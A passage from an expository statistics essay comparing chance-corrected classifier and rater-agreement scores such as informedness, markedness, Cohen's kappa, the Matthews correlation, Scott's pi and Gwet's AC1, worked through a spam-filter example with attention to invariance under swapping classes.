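If a classifier's bias equals the prevalence p, all four normalisers reduce to p(1 − p) and the scores are equal. For example, if 20 of 100 messages are spam and a filter flags 20 messages, 14 of them spam, then D = 0.10 and each score is 0.10/0.16 = 0.625.

The scores differ when p and b differ. Kappa's normaliser is the arithmetic mean of p(1 − b) and b(1 − p), and the Matthews correlation's normaliser is their geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is never smaller than the geometric mean, so kappa is never further from zero than the Matthews correlation.

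Kappa usually lies between informedness and markedness, as Abar and Loken (2010) report from simulations in *Peirce's i and Cohen's κ for 2×2 Measures of Rater Reliability*, but not always. Kappa's normaliser exceeds that of informedness by (b − p)(½ − p) and that of markedness by (b − p)(b − ½). When p and b are on the same side of one half, these differences have opposite signs and kappa lies in between. When p and b are on opposite sides, both differences are positive and kappa is closer to zero than both. This happened in one of Abar and Loken's later simulations, where two raters agreed on the obvious half of the cases. On the rest, one rater guessed "yes" 10% of the time and the other 90%. The mean of informedness and markedness was 0.40, and kappa was 0.29.

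The four scores have the same sign, so they agree on whether a classifier beats chance, but their normalisers differ, so they can disagree on which of two classifiers is better. They agree on the two spam filters whose F1 ranking depended on the choice of positive class. The second filter, which catches 18 spam messages and raises 20 false alarms, has D = 0.104 and scores higher than the first on all four (informedness 0.65, markedness 0.441, kappa 0.486 and Matthews correlation 0.536). Powers constructed a pair of tables for which the scores disagree. Markedness, kappa and the Matthews correlation are higher for the first table, with kappa at 0.213 against 0.186, while informedness is very slightly higher for the second, at 0.200 against 0.199. Two classifiers tested on the same set cannot differ in p as these tables do, so informedness ranks them exactly as D does.

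### Two slopes and their mean

Informedness and markedness are also slopes of least-squares lines. When truth and label are both written as 0 or 1, markedness is the slope of the line that predicts the truth from the label. The label has only two values, so the line passes through the average truth at each of them. Of the 70 messages that the filter passed, 5 are spam, so the average truth is 0.071. Among the 30 that it flagged, the average is 0.50. The markedness is the difference, 0.429.

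The least-squares line that predicts the label from the truth rises from 0.1875, the share of ordinary messages that the filter flagged, to 0.75, the share of spam that it flagged. Its slope is the difference, 0.5625, which is the informedness. In general, a least-squares slope is the covariance, D, divided by the variance of the variable used to predict the other, so the slope is D/[b(1 − b)] in one direction and D/[p(1 − p)] in the other.

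Swapping the classes replaces each variable with 1 minus itself. On a graph, this rotates the points and the fitted line by 180 degrees, which does not change the line's slope.

The Matthews correlation is the geometric mean of the two slopes, √(0.5625 × 0.429) = 0.491, with a minus sign if both slopes are negative. Its square, 0.241, is the share of the variance in the truth that the labels account for, and also the share of the variance in the labels that the truth accounts for. Powers also suggests reading the square as the joint probability that the prediction informs the truth and the truth marks the prediction, if the two are independent. Independence is hard to accept, since both slopes have D as their numerator and, as he points out, either slope determines the other once the margins are known.

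### A bettor at fair odds

Powers arrived at informedness in 2003 by thinking about gambling. A fair bookmaker sets odds so that a bettor who knows nothing breaks even in the long run. If 20% of messages are spam, a one-unit bet on "spam" should win 4 units if it is right, and a one-unit bet on "ordinary" should win a quarter of a unit. Either bet loses its stake if it is wrong.

Suppose a bettor follows the filter and stakes one unit on each of the 100 messages:

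| Bet | Number | Gain per bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam", right | 15 | +4 | +60 |
| "Spam", wrong | 15 | −1 | −15 |
| "Ordinary", right | 65 | +0.25 | +16.25 |
| "Ordinary", wrong | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| All | 100 | | +56.25 |

The average profit is 0.5625 units per bet, which is the informedness. The two are equal for any table. A winning unit bet returns 1/p on the positive class and 1/(1 − p) on the negative class, stake included, so the average profit is tp/p + tn/(1 − p) − 1, or recall plus specificity minus 1. A perfect bettor makes 80 + 20 = 100 units on the 100 messages, an average of 1. Informedness stays the same when the classes are interchanged because the bookmaker pays the same amounts whichever outcome is called "positive".

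The odds also show that the two kinds of error have different weights. Correcting a missed spam message turns a loss of 1 into a gain of 4, a difference of 5 units, while correcting a false alarm makes a difference of only 1.25. Invariance ensures that the larger weight goes to errors on the rarer class, regardless of which class is called positive.

Powers calls informedness the probability of an informed decision. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described the same idea much earlier, in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions* (1884). He supposed that an infallible observer makes some of the forecasts and a completely ignorant observer makes the rest. If the infallible observer makes a share i of the forecasts, and the ignorant one says "positive" at some rate j, then recall is i + (1 − i)j and the false positive rate is (1 − i)j. Informedness is the difference between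 them, which is i for any value of j. On this model, the spam filter classifies 56.25% of the messages infallibly and flags about 43% of the others blindly.

Abar and Loken tested the idea on simulated data. In one setting, 90% of 500 cases were truly positive, and the rater knew the answer for half of them and guessed "yes" half the time on the others. Over 1,000 such tables, informedness averaged 0.50, matching the share of known cases, while kappa averaged 0.27. However, they acknowledge that they generated the data from Peirce's model, so informedness was bound to recover the right figure.

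The model is an assumption that four counts cannot test, because any table with non-negative informedness fits it. Other models can fit the same table. Peirce's version requires the classifier to know the answer for the same share of positive and negative cases. Suppose instead that the spam filter may know more about one class than the other, and that when it doesn't know the answer, it guesses by flagging messages at its overall rate of 30%. The counts then fit a filter that knows the answer for 64% of the spam and 37.5% of the ordinary mail. Together these are 43% of all messages, which is the markedness, not the informedness. "Probability of an informed decision" therefore describes informedness fairly only if the classifier knows the answer for the same share of both classes. Abar and Loken doubt that this always holds for forecasters, since a day with no chance of a tornado may be easier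 to recognise than a day with one. The betting interpretation does not need this assumption.

### Names and dates

Researchers have invented these scores several times, mostly without knowing of earlier versions. Gilbert's calculation of what Finley would get by chance and Peirce's note both appeared within months of Finley's article. M. H. Doolittle, another critic, proposed multiplying informedness by markedness, which gives the square of the Matthews correlation. Henry Farquhar objected that the product mixes a test of how many tornadoes Finley predicted with a test of how many of his predictions came true.

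Peirce had imagined an infallible prophet whose predictions match the weather. Doolittle remarked that markedness comes from imagining the opposite, an all-powerful Djinn who makes the weather match some of the predictions and leaves the rest to chance. Ebert and Milne side with Farquhar, using an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If a shopper's basket does not match his list, the mistake is in the basket, but if a detective following him writes a list that does not match the basket, the mistake is in the list. A forecaster is in the detective's position, so Ebert and Milne accept informedness as a measure of forecasting skill and reject markedness, along with any score that combines the two. Their argument is persuasive for forecasts, but it does not apply to the two doctors, since neither set of opinions is the standard. Class-exchange invariance is no reason to prefer either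 informedness or markedness, because both have it.

Doolittle also described kappa, in 1888, and dismissed it as having no scientific value. The meteorologist Heidke reintroduced it in 1926, and Cohen again in 1960. W. J. Youden reintroduced informedness in 1950, for medical tests. Weather forecasters gave it three more names in the twentieth century, according to Abar and Loken. Psychologists call markedness DeltaP and informedness DeltaP′, and Powers cites evidence that DeltaP predicts well how strongly people associate a cue with an outcome.

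| Score | Other names | Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Informedness | Peirce's i, Peirce skill score, Youden's J, Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant, Kuipers performance index, true skill statistic, DeltaP′ | 0.523 |
| Markedness | Clayton skill score, DeltaP | 0.271 |
| Matthews correlation | phi coefficient | 0.377 |
| Kappa | Heidke skill score | 0.355 |

Finley's forecasts score from 0.271 to 0.523 depending on the measure, but none of the four scores would change if "no tornado" were the positive class.

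The invariance received little attention for most of this history. By about 2000, meteorologists were discussing scores that stay the same when an event and its absence are swapped. Powers (2015), in *Evaluation Evaluation*, first published in 2008, stated the property for informedness, markedness and kappa together. He described each as a raw score minus its chance level, rescaled, and observed that all three "remain unchanged when we flip to the Inverse problem". He did not list the Matthews correlation, but it is also invariant, because swapping the classes changes neither the product of informedness and markedness nor their sign.

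## Is it the subtraction or the rescaling that makes a score invariant?

Subtracting the chance level does not by itself make a score invariant. The filter's recall exceeds chance by 0.45 when spam is the positive class, but by only 0.1125 when ordinary mail is. For F1, the differences are 0.36 and 0.12. Accuracy exceeds chance by 0.18 either way, but it is invariant even without the subtraction.

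Subtracting the chance value leaves a multiple of D, such as D/p for recall or 2D/(p + b) for F1. D is the same for both classes but the multiplier usually isn't, so the rescaling has to cancel any difference to make the score invariant.

### The largest possible excess

One natural divisor is the largest excess over chance that any classifier could reach on the same mail. For recall, the excess is D/p. At a given prevalence, D is largest for a perfect filter, where it equals p(1 − p). True positives cannot outnumber the spam or the flagged messages, so D is at most b(1 − p) if b is below p and at most p(1 − b) if b is above p, and both limits are smaller than p(1 − p).

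The largest possible excess over chance is then p(1 − p)/p = 1 − p, or 0.80, for recall and p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p, or 0.20, for specificity. Dividing each observed excess by its maximum gives 0.45/0.80 = 0.5625 for spam and 0.1125/0.20 = 0.5625 for ordinary mail, both equal to the informedness. The filter achieved the same fraction of the maximum excess for both classes, although that maximum was much smaller for ordinary mail.

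Precision and negative predictive value are rescaled using the other margin, the bias b. When b is fixed, D is at most b(1 − b), so the largest possible excess is 1 − b = 0.70 for precision and b = 0.30 for negative predictive value. Dividing the filter's excesses, 0.30 and 0.129, by these maximums gives the markedness, 0.429, in both cases.

### A ceiling of 1

The textbook recipe divides by 1 minus the chance level. Its ceiling, the score that it treats as the best possible, is always 1. For recall this gives

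(0.75 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) = 0.643 = D/[p(1 − b)]

and for specificity

(0.8125 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.375 = D/[b(1 − p)]

Corrected recall falls from 0.643 to 0.375 when ordinary mail becomes the positive class, so it isn't invariant. The correction for chance still works, since a blind guesser averages 0 either way.

The filter avoids 9 of the blind guesser's 14 misses (0.643) and 9 of its 24 false alarms (0.375). Exchanging the classes turns misses into false alarms and vice versa, so the two fractions swap.

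### Straight lines in accuracy

The textbook recipe makes some scores, including F1, invariant. Statisticians found examples of this long before they had a general account. Joseph Fleiss showed in 1975, and Frits Zegers again in 1986, that accuracy and F1 both become Cohen's kappa after correction. In *On Similarity Indices and Correction for Chance Agreement*, Albatineh, Niewiadomska-Bugaj and Mihalko (2006) examined 28 indices for comparing two clusterings of the same data. They found that only 22 were different and that some of those became equivalent once corrected, and concluded that the choice of index matters less after correction.

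The general account rests on how the four counts move together. With the margins fixed, one more true positive brings one more true negative, one fewer false positive and one fewer false negative. Accuracy rises by 0.02 for the 100 messages, and F1 rises by 0.04, since its denominator of 50 does not move. At given margins, then, F1 is a straight-line function of accuracy. For the filter's margins it is 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0.60 at an accuracy of 0.80. Matthijs Warrens, a statistician then at Leiden University, studied every score of this kind, that is, every score of the form

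score = λ + μ × accuracy

where λ and μ may depend on p and b but on nothing else. Recall belongs to the family, with λ = −1.25 and μ = 2.5 at the filter's margins. So does the Matthews correlation.

The average of a straight-line function is the function of the average, so the chance level of such a score is λ + μE, where E is the chance level of accuracy. Putting this into the textbook recipe cancels λ from the numerator and leaves

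corrected score = (accuracy − E)/(A₁ − E), with A₁ = (1 − λ)/μ

Here A₁ is the accuracy at which the line reaches 1. Two scores with the same A₁ become identical after correction, even if they differed before. Warrens (2008), in *On similarity coefficients for 2x2 tables and correction for chance*, credits this result to Albatineh and colleagues.

For the filter, E is 0.62 and the numerator is 0.18 for all three scores, so only A₁ varies. F1 reaches 1 when accuracy does, so A₁ is 1 and the corrected score is 0.18/0.38 = 0.474. Recall reaches 1 when the 30 flagged messages include all 20 spam messages and 10 false alarms, which gives A₁ = 0.90 and a corrected score of 0.18/0.28 = 0.643. Precision cannot reach 1 with 30 flags, because there are only 20 spam messages. Its line crosses 1 at an impossible accuracy of 1.10, so the corrected score is 0.18/0.48 = 0.375.

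Interchanging the classes does not change accuracy or E. Within this family, a corrected score above or below chance therefore changes if and only if A₁ changes, which depends on the ceiling.

### Weighted kappa

Warrens (2011), in *Chance-Corrected Measures for 2×2 Tables That Coincide With Weighted Kappa*, worked out A₁ for a class of familiar scores. Each score is a fraction whose numerator is a weighted sum of TP and TN, and whose denominator adds weighted counts of the two kinds of error to that sum. His Theorem 1 shows that such a fraction is linear in accuracy when the weights on the two correct cells have the same sum as the weights on the two wrong cells. As the counts move, each step adds one case to both correct cells and takes one from both wrong cells, so the denominator stays constant only if the two sums are equal.

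After scaling each pair of weights to add up to 1, two free numbers remain:

score = [w·TP + (1 − w)·TN] / [w·TP + (1 − w)·TN + r·FN + (1 − r)·FP]

The weight w divides the credit between true positives and true negatives, and r divides the penalty between false negatives and false positives. The formula gives recall when w = 1 and r = 1, accuracy when both are ½, and F1 when w = 1 and r = ½.

His Theorem 2 says that scores with the same r coincide after correction, whatever their w. The reason is that A₁ works out as 1 + (2r − 1)(p − b), which does not contain w. Theorem 3 then puts in the usual chance level of accuracy, pb + (1 − p)(1 − b). Subtracting it from A₁ leaves 2r·p(1 − b) + 2(1 − r)·b(1 − p), and the numerator, accuracy minus its chance level, is 2D. Cancelling the 2 gives

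κ(r) = D / [r·p(1 − b) + (1 − r)·b(1 − p)]

This is weighted kappa, which medical statisticians use when a missed illness and a false alarm have different consequences. Cohen's 1968 "weighted kappa", for ordered categories such as mild, moderate and severe, is a separate statistic. The denominator contains the guesser's misses, p(1 − b) = 0.14 of all messages, and its false alarms, b(1 − p) = 0.24 of all messages. So κ(r) is the share of the guesser's errors that the filter avoids, weighting each miss by r and each false alarm by 1 − r.

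| Score | w | r | Filter | Chance level | Corrected | Becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.643 | κ(1) |
| Negative predictive value | 0 | 1 | 0.929 | 0.80 | 0.643 | κ(1) |
| F1, spam positive | 1 | ½ | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.474 | κ(½) |
| Accuracy | ½ | ½ | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.474 | κ(½) |
| F1, ordinary mail positive | 0 | ½ | 0.867 | 0.747 | 0.474 | κ(½) |
| Precision | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.375 | κ(0) |
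| Specificity | 0 | 0 | 0.8125 | 0.70 | 0.375 | κ(0) |

Chance correction turns seven raw scores into three, κ(0), κ(½) and κ(1), and κ(½) is Cohen's kappa. The labels κ(0) and κ(1) are easy to reverse. Warrens's closing discussion describes κ(1) as concerned only with false positives, but his list of results shows recall becoming κ(1), and recall counts only false negatives as errors.

Chance correction makes some scores coincide, but the choice between others still matters. Recall and precision still differ after correction (0.643 and 0.375) because they weight the two kinds of error differently, and subtracting chance can't change that.

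### What class exchange does to κ(r)

In the raw formula, exchanging the classes replaces w with 1 − w and r with 1 − r, which reverses the order of the table's rows.

Correction removes w, so only the change in r remains, and κ(r) becomes κ(1 − r). Interchanging the classes replaces p by 1 − p and b by 1 − b, which swaps p(1 − b) and b(1 − p) in the denominator, so the weight r moves from misses to false alarms. The denominators before and after differ by (2r − 1)(p − b), which is zero for all margins only when r = ½. Cohen's kappa is therefore the only invariant member of this family, as the rule for normalisers from the previous section implies.

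For any other r, the score is invariant only when p = b, that is, when the filter flags exactly as many messages as there are spam messages. The filter then makes as many misses as false alarms, and so does a guesser with the same margins, on average, so the way r divides the weight between the two errors doesn't matter.

F1 shows how much the correction can change a score's character. Its two raw values, 0.60 and 0.867, become the same number:

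(0.60 − 0.24)/(1 − 0.24) = 0.36/0.76 = 0.474

(0.867 − 0.747)/(1 − 0.747) = 0.12/0.253 = 0.474

F1 exceeds chance by 2D/(p + b), and the distance from chance to 1 is (p + b − 2pb)/(p + b). Dividing the first by the second cancels the shared denominator p + b, which depends on which class is called positive, and leaves kappa, 2D/(p + b − 2pb).

Correcting F1 for chance makes it depend on true negatives, so anyone who chose F1 because it ignores them loses that property. If the filter correctly passes 900 more ordinary messages, raw F1 stays at 0.60, but its chance level falls from 0.24 to 0.024 because it depends on the total number of messages. Corrected F1 therefore rises from 0.474 to 0.590.

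Just as F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, kappa is the harmonic mean of corrected recall and corrected precision, here 0.643 and 0.375. Their geometric mean, 0.491, is the Matthews correlation. Interchanging the classes swaps the two corrected scores, so any average that treats them alike is invariant.

Warrens also proved that if several scores have the same corrected value, their average has that corrected value too. The mean of the two F1 scores, which machine learning researchers call macro-F1, is 0.733 for the filter. It is invariant before correction, and its corrected value is 0.474, the same as that of each F1 score.

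### Other choices of ceiling

The ceiling of 1 is a convention. *On Association Coefficients, Correction for Chance, and Correction for Maximum Value* (Warrens, 2013) states that if one score is a straight-line function of another at given margins, the two coincide after correction if and only if their ceilings obey the same relation. Recall and accuracy are related in this way, but at the filter's margins a recall of 1 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.90. Giving both a ceiling of 1 breaks the relation, so their corrected values differ.

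Lippitt and colleagues call it "unnatural" to keep the ceiling at 1 for every transformation of a score, so they transform the ceiling along with the score. If accuracy has a ceiling of 1, the matching ceiling for recall at the filter's margins is 1.25. Corrected recall is then 0.45/(1.25 − 0.30) = 0.474, which equals kappa and is just as invariant. No recall can reach 1.25, and they acknowledge that this stretches the idea of a maximum. The result also depends on which score starts with a ceiling of 1. If recall does, accuracy must have a ceiling of 0.90, and both corrected scores then equal κ(1), which changes when the classes are interchanged.

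A more literal ceiling is the highest value that a score can take at the observed margins, which is 0.90 for accuracy here. Every score in the family reaches its maximum at the same table, because each rises with accuracy. All of them therefore have the same corrected value, (accuracy − E)/(best accuracy − E), or 0.18/0.28 = 0.643. Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*, proved this and identified the common value as a coefficient that the psychologist Jane Loevinger used in the 1940s to compare test questions:

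H = D / min[p(1 − b), b(1 − p)]

Class exchange swaps the two quantities in the brackets, so H is invariant. With this ceiling even recall and precision become invariant.

The table below gives each corrected score twice, with spam as the positive class and then with ordinary mail.

| Raw score | Chance subtracted only | Ceiling of 1 | Largest excess at the same prevalence | Best score at the same margins |
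|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.45, 0.1125 | 0.643, 0.375 | 0.5625, 0.5625 | 0.643, 0.643 |
| Precision | 0.30, 0.129 | 0.375, 0.643 | 0.375, 0.643 | 0.643, 0.643 |
| F1 | 0.36, 0.12 | 0.474, 0.474 | 0.45, 0.60 | 0.643, 0.643 |
| Accuracy | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.474, 0.474 | 0.5625, 0.5625 | 0.643, 0.643 |

Chance-corrected recall is invariant only with the prevalence ceiling, and chance-corrected F1 only with a ceiling of 1. A researcher therefore has to know the ceiling as well as the raw score to tell whether a chance-corrected measure is invariant.

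H can equal 1 for a nearly useless filter, so having the tidiest column is not a good reason to prefer it. A filter that flags a single message, correctly, has H = 1, since no filter with one flag could do better. So does a filter that flags 99 messages and passes one ordinary message. H suits Loevinger's problem, because if everyone who answers a hard question correctly also answers an easier one correctly, the two questions fit together perfectly, although more people pass the easier one. Raters are different, as Warrens notes. Two doctors who call different numbers of patients ill do not fully agree, so a measure of their agreement arguably should not reach 1.

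The differences between the scores are better located in the rescaling than in the chance level. Powers places them in the chance level by inverting the textbook formula to find the expected accuracy that would make a given score a kind of kappa. For informedness, the filter's accuracy of 0.80 and score of 0.5625 imply an expected accuracy of 0.543. But a guesser with the same margins has an informedness of 0, which implies an expected accuracy of 0.62. This chance level depends on how well the filter did, so it isn't a chance level in the ordinary sense. Keeping 0.62 for both the filter and the guesser and giving accuracy a ceiling of 0.94 reproduces informedness for every table with these margins.

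### Jaccard, which no ceiling rescues

The Jaccard index, TP/(TP + FP + FN), always ranks classifiers in the same order as F1, because Jaccard = F1/(2 − F1). But it lies outside Warrens's family, because the weights in its denominator add up to 1 for the correct cells and 2 for the wrong ones, and these totals would have to be equal. In shares, the denominator is p + b − tp. At fixed margins, this shrinks when the filter gains a true positive, so Jaccard is a nonlinear function of accuracy.

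The filter's Jaccard index is 0.429, and the guesser's expected table gives 6/44 = 0.136. The textbook recipe then yields

(0.429 − 0.136)/(1 − 0.136) = 0.338

With ordinary mail as the positive class, the Jaccard index is 0.765, the expected table gives 56/94 = 0.596, and the corrected value is 0.418. Because Jaccard is nonlinear, scoring the expected table only approximates the average score under chance, but this does not explain the gap between the two classes' corrected values. Averaging Jaccard over all the ways of flagging 30 messages at random gives corrected values of about 0.337 for spam and 0.417 for ordinary mail.

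In the approximate version, corrected Jaccard is kappa multiplied by (p + b)/2 and divided by tp + fp + fn. The multiplier is 25/35 for spam, because 20 messages are spam, 30 are flagged and 35 are spam or flagged. For ordinary mail it is 75/85. Because the multiplier depends on tp, no divisor built from p and b alone can cancel it. Using the best score at the same margins as the ceiling made every score in the table agree, but here it gives 0.551 for spam and 0.605 for ordinary mail.

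Jaccard and F1 can each be computed from the other, but the order of conversion and chance correction affects the result. Converting a Jaccard index of 0.429 to an F1 of 0.60 and then correcting gives 0.474, whichever class is positive. Correcting first gives 0.338 or 0.418, depending on which class is positive, and converting those to the F1 scale gives 0.506 or 0.590, which still differ.

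## Does invariance depend on how chance is modelled?

So far, guessing has meant flagging as many messages as the filter does, but picking them blindly. Cohen's kappa uses this model of chance. The best-known alternatives, Scott's pi, Bennett's S and Gwet's AC1, are based on different models and so subtract a different amount from the same accuracy. All four coefficients stay the same when the classes are interchanged, but their values for the same spam filter range from 0.47 to 0.68, and only kappa is reliably zero for a blind guesser.

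### Four models of guessing

All four coefficients apply the textbook recipe to accuracy, with a ceiling of 1:

(accuracy − E)/(1 − E)

where E is the agreement that the model attributes to chance. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, trace the differences between kappa, pi and S to their inventors' assumptions about how a guesser behaves.

Cohen assumed that each rater guesses "positive" at that rater's own observed rate. This gives the chance level of accuracy used so far, pb + (1 − p)(1 − b), which is 0.62 for the filter.

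Scott (1955) assumed that both raters guess from one shared distribution, which reflects how common the classes are in the world. He estimated it by pooling the two sets of labels, so the share of positives is m = (p + b)/2 and E = m² + (1 − m)². Of the 200 labels in the filter's table (100 true and 100 predicted), 50 are positive, so m is 0.25, E is 0.625 and pi is 0.467.

Fleiss extended pi to any number of raters in 1971 by replacing accuracy with the share of pairs of raters who agree. If two of three doctors call an X-ray abnormal, one of the three pairs agrees. He called the result kappa, although with two raters it equals Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio describe how computational linguists adopted this coefficient as their standard after 1996, often under the name kappa, so "kappa" in a paper may refer to this coefficient or to Cohen's.

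Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein proposed the simplest model in 1954, in which a guesser picks every class equally often. With two classes, E is ½ and S is 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0.60 for the filter. Artstein and Poesio repeat Scott's objection that unused classes inflate the score. If the filter's owner adds a third label, "unsure", that no message receives, E falls to ⅓ and S rises to 0.70, although no decision has changed.

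In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) objects that kappa and pi treat every label as a possible guess. In Gwet's model, a rater knows the answer for some cases and guesses the rest by tossing a fair coin. An agreement is due to chance if at least one rater guessed. A fair coin matches any label half the time, so E is half the share of cases on which at least one rater guessed.

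The share of cases with a guess cannbe calculated from the table, so Gwet approximates it by 4m(1 − m), the variance of a label drawn from the pool divided by the largest variance possible. The reasoning is that when a condition is rare, frequent coin-toss guesses would push the labels towards an even split. This gives E = 2m(1 − m). For the filter, the estimated share is 0.75, so E is 0.375 and AC1 is 0.68. The approximation is rough, because the labels also split evenly when half the cases really are positive and nobody guesses.

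| Coefficient | How a guesser behaves | E | Filter, spam positive | Filter, ordinary mail positive | 30 blind flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater guesses at their own rate | pb + (1 − p)(1 − b) | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0 |
| Scott's pi | Both raters guess at the pooled rate | m² + (1 − m)² | 0.467 | 0.467 | −0.013 |
| Bennett's S | Both raters toss a fair coin | ½ | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
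| Gwet's AC1 | Raters toss a fair coin on some cases | 2m(1 − m) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.392 |

### Why class exchange changes none of them

Accuracy is the same whichever class is positive, so swapping the classes can change the score only through E. Warrens shows that a coefficient of this form falls as E rises, as long as accuracy is below 1. The coefficient is therefore invariant exactly when E(p, b) = E(1 − p, 1 − b) for all margins. Swapping the classes turns m into 1 − m, which only reorders the terms or factors in the table's formulas for E, so those coefficients are invariant.

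Even an arbitrary chance term can meet this condition. If E were set to 0.10 for every table, the filter would score 0.778 whichever class was positive, and the blind guesser would score 0.578. A chance model fails the condition only if it treats the two classes differently. For example, if E counted only the chance matches on positive cases, pb, the filter would score 0.787 with spam as the positive class and 0.545 with ordinary mail. Invariance therefore shows only that a coefficient's chance term treats the classes alike, not that the coefficient corrects for chance properly.

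Warrens also considers a model from Goodman and Kruskal in which E is the pooled share of the more common class, 0.75 for the filter. The resulting coefficient is also invariant, but it is only 0.20 for the filter and −0.52 for the blind guesser.

The chance model also determines what other raw scores become after correction. F1 corrected with a maximum of 1 becomes Cohen's kappa only if chance follows Cohen's model. Warrens proves that it becomes pi under Scott's model and S under Bennett's. The filter's two F1 values, 0.60 and 0.867, both become 0.467 under Scott's model and 0.60 under Bennett's.

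### Shuffling the labels

We can find what blind guessing would produce at given margins by writing the filter's decisions on 100 cards, 30 marked "flag" and 70 marked "pass", then shuffling them and dealing one to each message. Every order has the same margins. Each message receives a flag in 30% of all orders, so tp averages exactly pb, as in the guesser's expected table, and the average excess D is zero.

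Suppose the filter flags one of five messages, two of which are spam, so pb is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The flag lands on spam in two of the five possible positions, giving D = 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.12, and on ordinary mail in the other three, giving D = 0 − 0.08 = −0.08. The five values of D sum to 2 × 0.12 − 3 × 0.08 = 0.

Shuffling doesn't change the margins or any normaliser computed from them. Informedness, markedness, kappa and the Matthews correlation all divide D by such a normaliser, so each averages exactly zero over all shufflings, however many messages there are.

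Warrens gives the corresponding result for accuracy, whose average over all shufflings is Cohen's E. A coefficient of the form (accuracy − E)/(1 − E) averages zero only if its E equals that average, so only Cohen's kappa averages zero at all margins. Pi, S and AC1 do so at particular margins, pi when p = b and S when either margin is one half.

The error can be positive or negative. At p = 0.2 and b = 0.3, S and AC1 are well above zero for the guesser because both sets of labels are mostly negative and so match 62% of the time, more than the 50% expected from coin flips. At p = 0.8 and b = 0.2, a blind guesser matches only 32% of the time. The pooled share is one half, so E is 0.50 in all three alternative models, and pi, S and AC1 are all −0.36.

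The most damaging comparison for a classifier is with having no filter. A filter that flags nothing has a kappa of 0 and, because its pooled share is 0.10, a pi of −0.11. Its S is 0.60, the same as the real filter's, and its AC1 is 0.756, higher than the real filter's 0.68.

Gwet's AC1 model does not cover a guesser who flags 30% of messages, or none, because it assumes that every guess is a fair coin toss and that every label that is not a guess is correct. Two raters who toss fair coins on every case get an AC1 of about zero. But doctors who know that a disease is rare are unlikely to guess "ill" half the time, and a classifier with no useful information usually shifts its predictions towards the larger class.

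Shuffling can't determine which chance model suits raters, because it takes both margins as given. If two doctors share one underlying rate of positive ratings, their totals differ only by chance, and Scott's model describes them better. Blackman and Koval (1993), in *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables*, found that pi and kappa are equivalent in large samples under a standard model of rater agreement. The choice between them matters when the margins differ by more than chance.

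### A mistaken formula for Fleiss kappa

In his 2012 paper on kappa, Powers writes Fleiss kappa for two raters as a multiple of D. In the notation used here, his equation (6) is D/[m(1 − m)], which would place Fleiss kappa among the scores that divide D by a normaliser. The equation is wrong and gives scores that are too high.

The correct form follows from writing each margin as a distance from the pooled share. Let d = (p − b)/2, which also equals (fn − fp)/2. Then p = m + d and b = m − d, so pb = m² − d². The true positives exceed Scott's chance value by

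tp − m² = (tp − pb) − d² = D − d²

and the true negatives exceed theirs by the same amount. Accuracy minus E is therefore 2(D − d²). The denominator, 1 − E, is 2m(1 − m), and so

Scott's pi = [D − ((fp − fn)/2)²] / [m(1 − m)]

For the filter, the correct form gives (0.09 − 0.0025)/0.1875 = 0.467, while equation (6) gives 0.48. The correct form agrees with the one Warrens lists, [4·tp·tn − (fp + fn)²]/[(p + b)(2 − p − b)].

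Powers's own results contradict equation (6). The equation gives 0 for any blind guesser, because D = 0, but his table of worked cases correctly gives −36% for a guesser with a prevalence of 80% and a bias of 20%. The table also includes a classifier that knows the answer 15% of the time and otherwise guesses with that bias, which has an informedness of 0.15 and a kappa of 0.08. Its Fleiss kappa is −17% in the table, while equation (6) would give about +10%.

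A third check uses Warrens's proof that pi is never higher than Cohen's kappa. In the same notation, kappa is D/[m(1 − m) + d²], so equation (6) exceeds kappa whenever D is positive and the margins differ. Exchanging the classes does not reveal the mistake, because it reverses the sign of d but leaves d² unchanged, so the wrong formula is also invariant.

Powers remarks that the various kappas differ only in how the denominator averages prevalence and bias. This is true of Cohen's kappa, informedness, markedness and the Matthews correlation, which always have the same sign. It is not true of pi, which also falls when the two margins differ and so can be negative for a classifier that performs better than chance, as in the 15% case. Powers uses this as an argument against pi for classifiers, and it is a good one, because a classifier with a badly placed threshold may still be informative.

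For raters, the opposite argument can apply. Suppose two doctors agree that 15 of 100 X-rays are abnormal and disagree on 20 others. If the disagreements split 10 and 10, pi and kappa are both 0.467. If Dr B alone calls all 20 abnormal, pi is still 0.467 but kappa rises to 0.494, so a consistent difference in the doctors' standards has raised kappa. Warrens, following the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, calls coefficients like Scott's pi agreement indices and those like Cohen's kappa association indices. Artstein and Poesio report that some linguists reject kappa as a measure of agreement for Krippendorff's reasons, while others recommend publishing both coefficients because the two can fall on opposite sides of the customary threshold of 0.67.

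### High agreement with a low kappa

The best-known complaint against kappa is that it can be low when two raters agree on almost everything. Suppose two doctors agree that 90 of 100 X-rays are normal and 2 are abnormal, and disagree on the other 8, four in each direction. They agree on 92% of the X-rays. Each doctor calls 94% normal, so Cohen's E is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887 and kappa is 0.033/0.113 = 0.29. If they had agreed on 46 normal and 46 abnormal X-rays, with the 8 disagreements split the same way, kappa would be 0.84.

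*Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* cites a 1990 article by Feinstein and Cicchetti for this behaviour, which researchers now call the kappa paradox. Pi has the same problem, and is also 0.29 here because the doctors' margins are equal. Gwet gives a more extreme table, in which two raters agree that 118 of 125 people are positive and disagree on the other 7. Their agreement is 94.4%, but pi is −0.029, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests.

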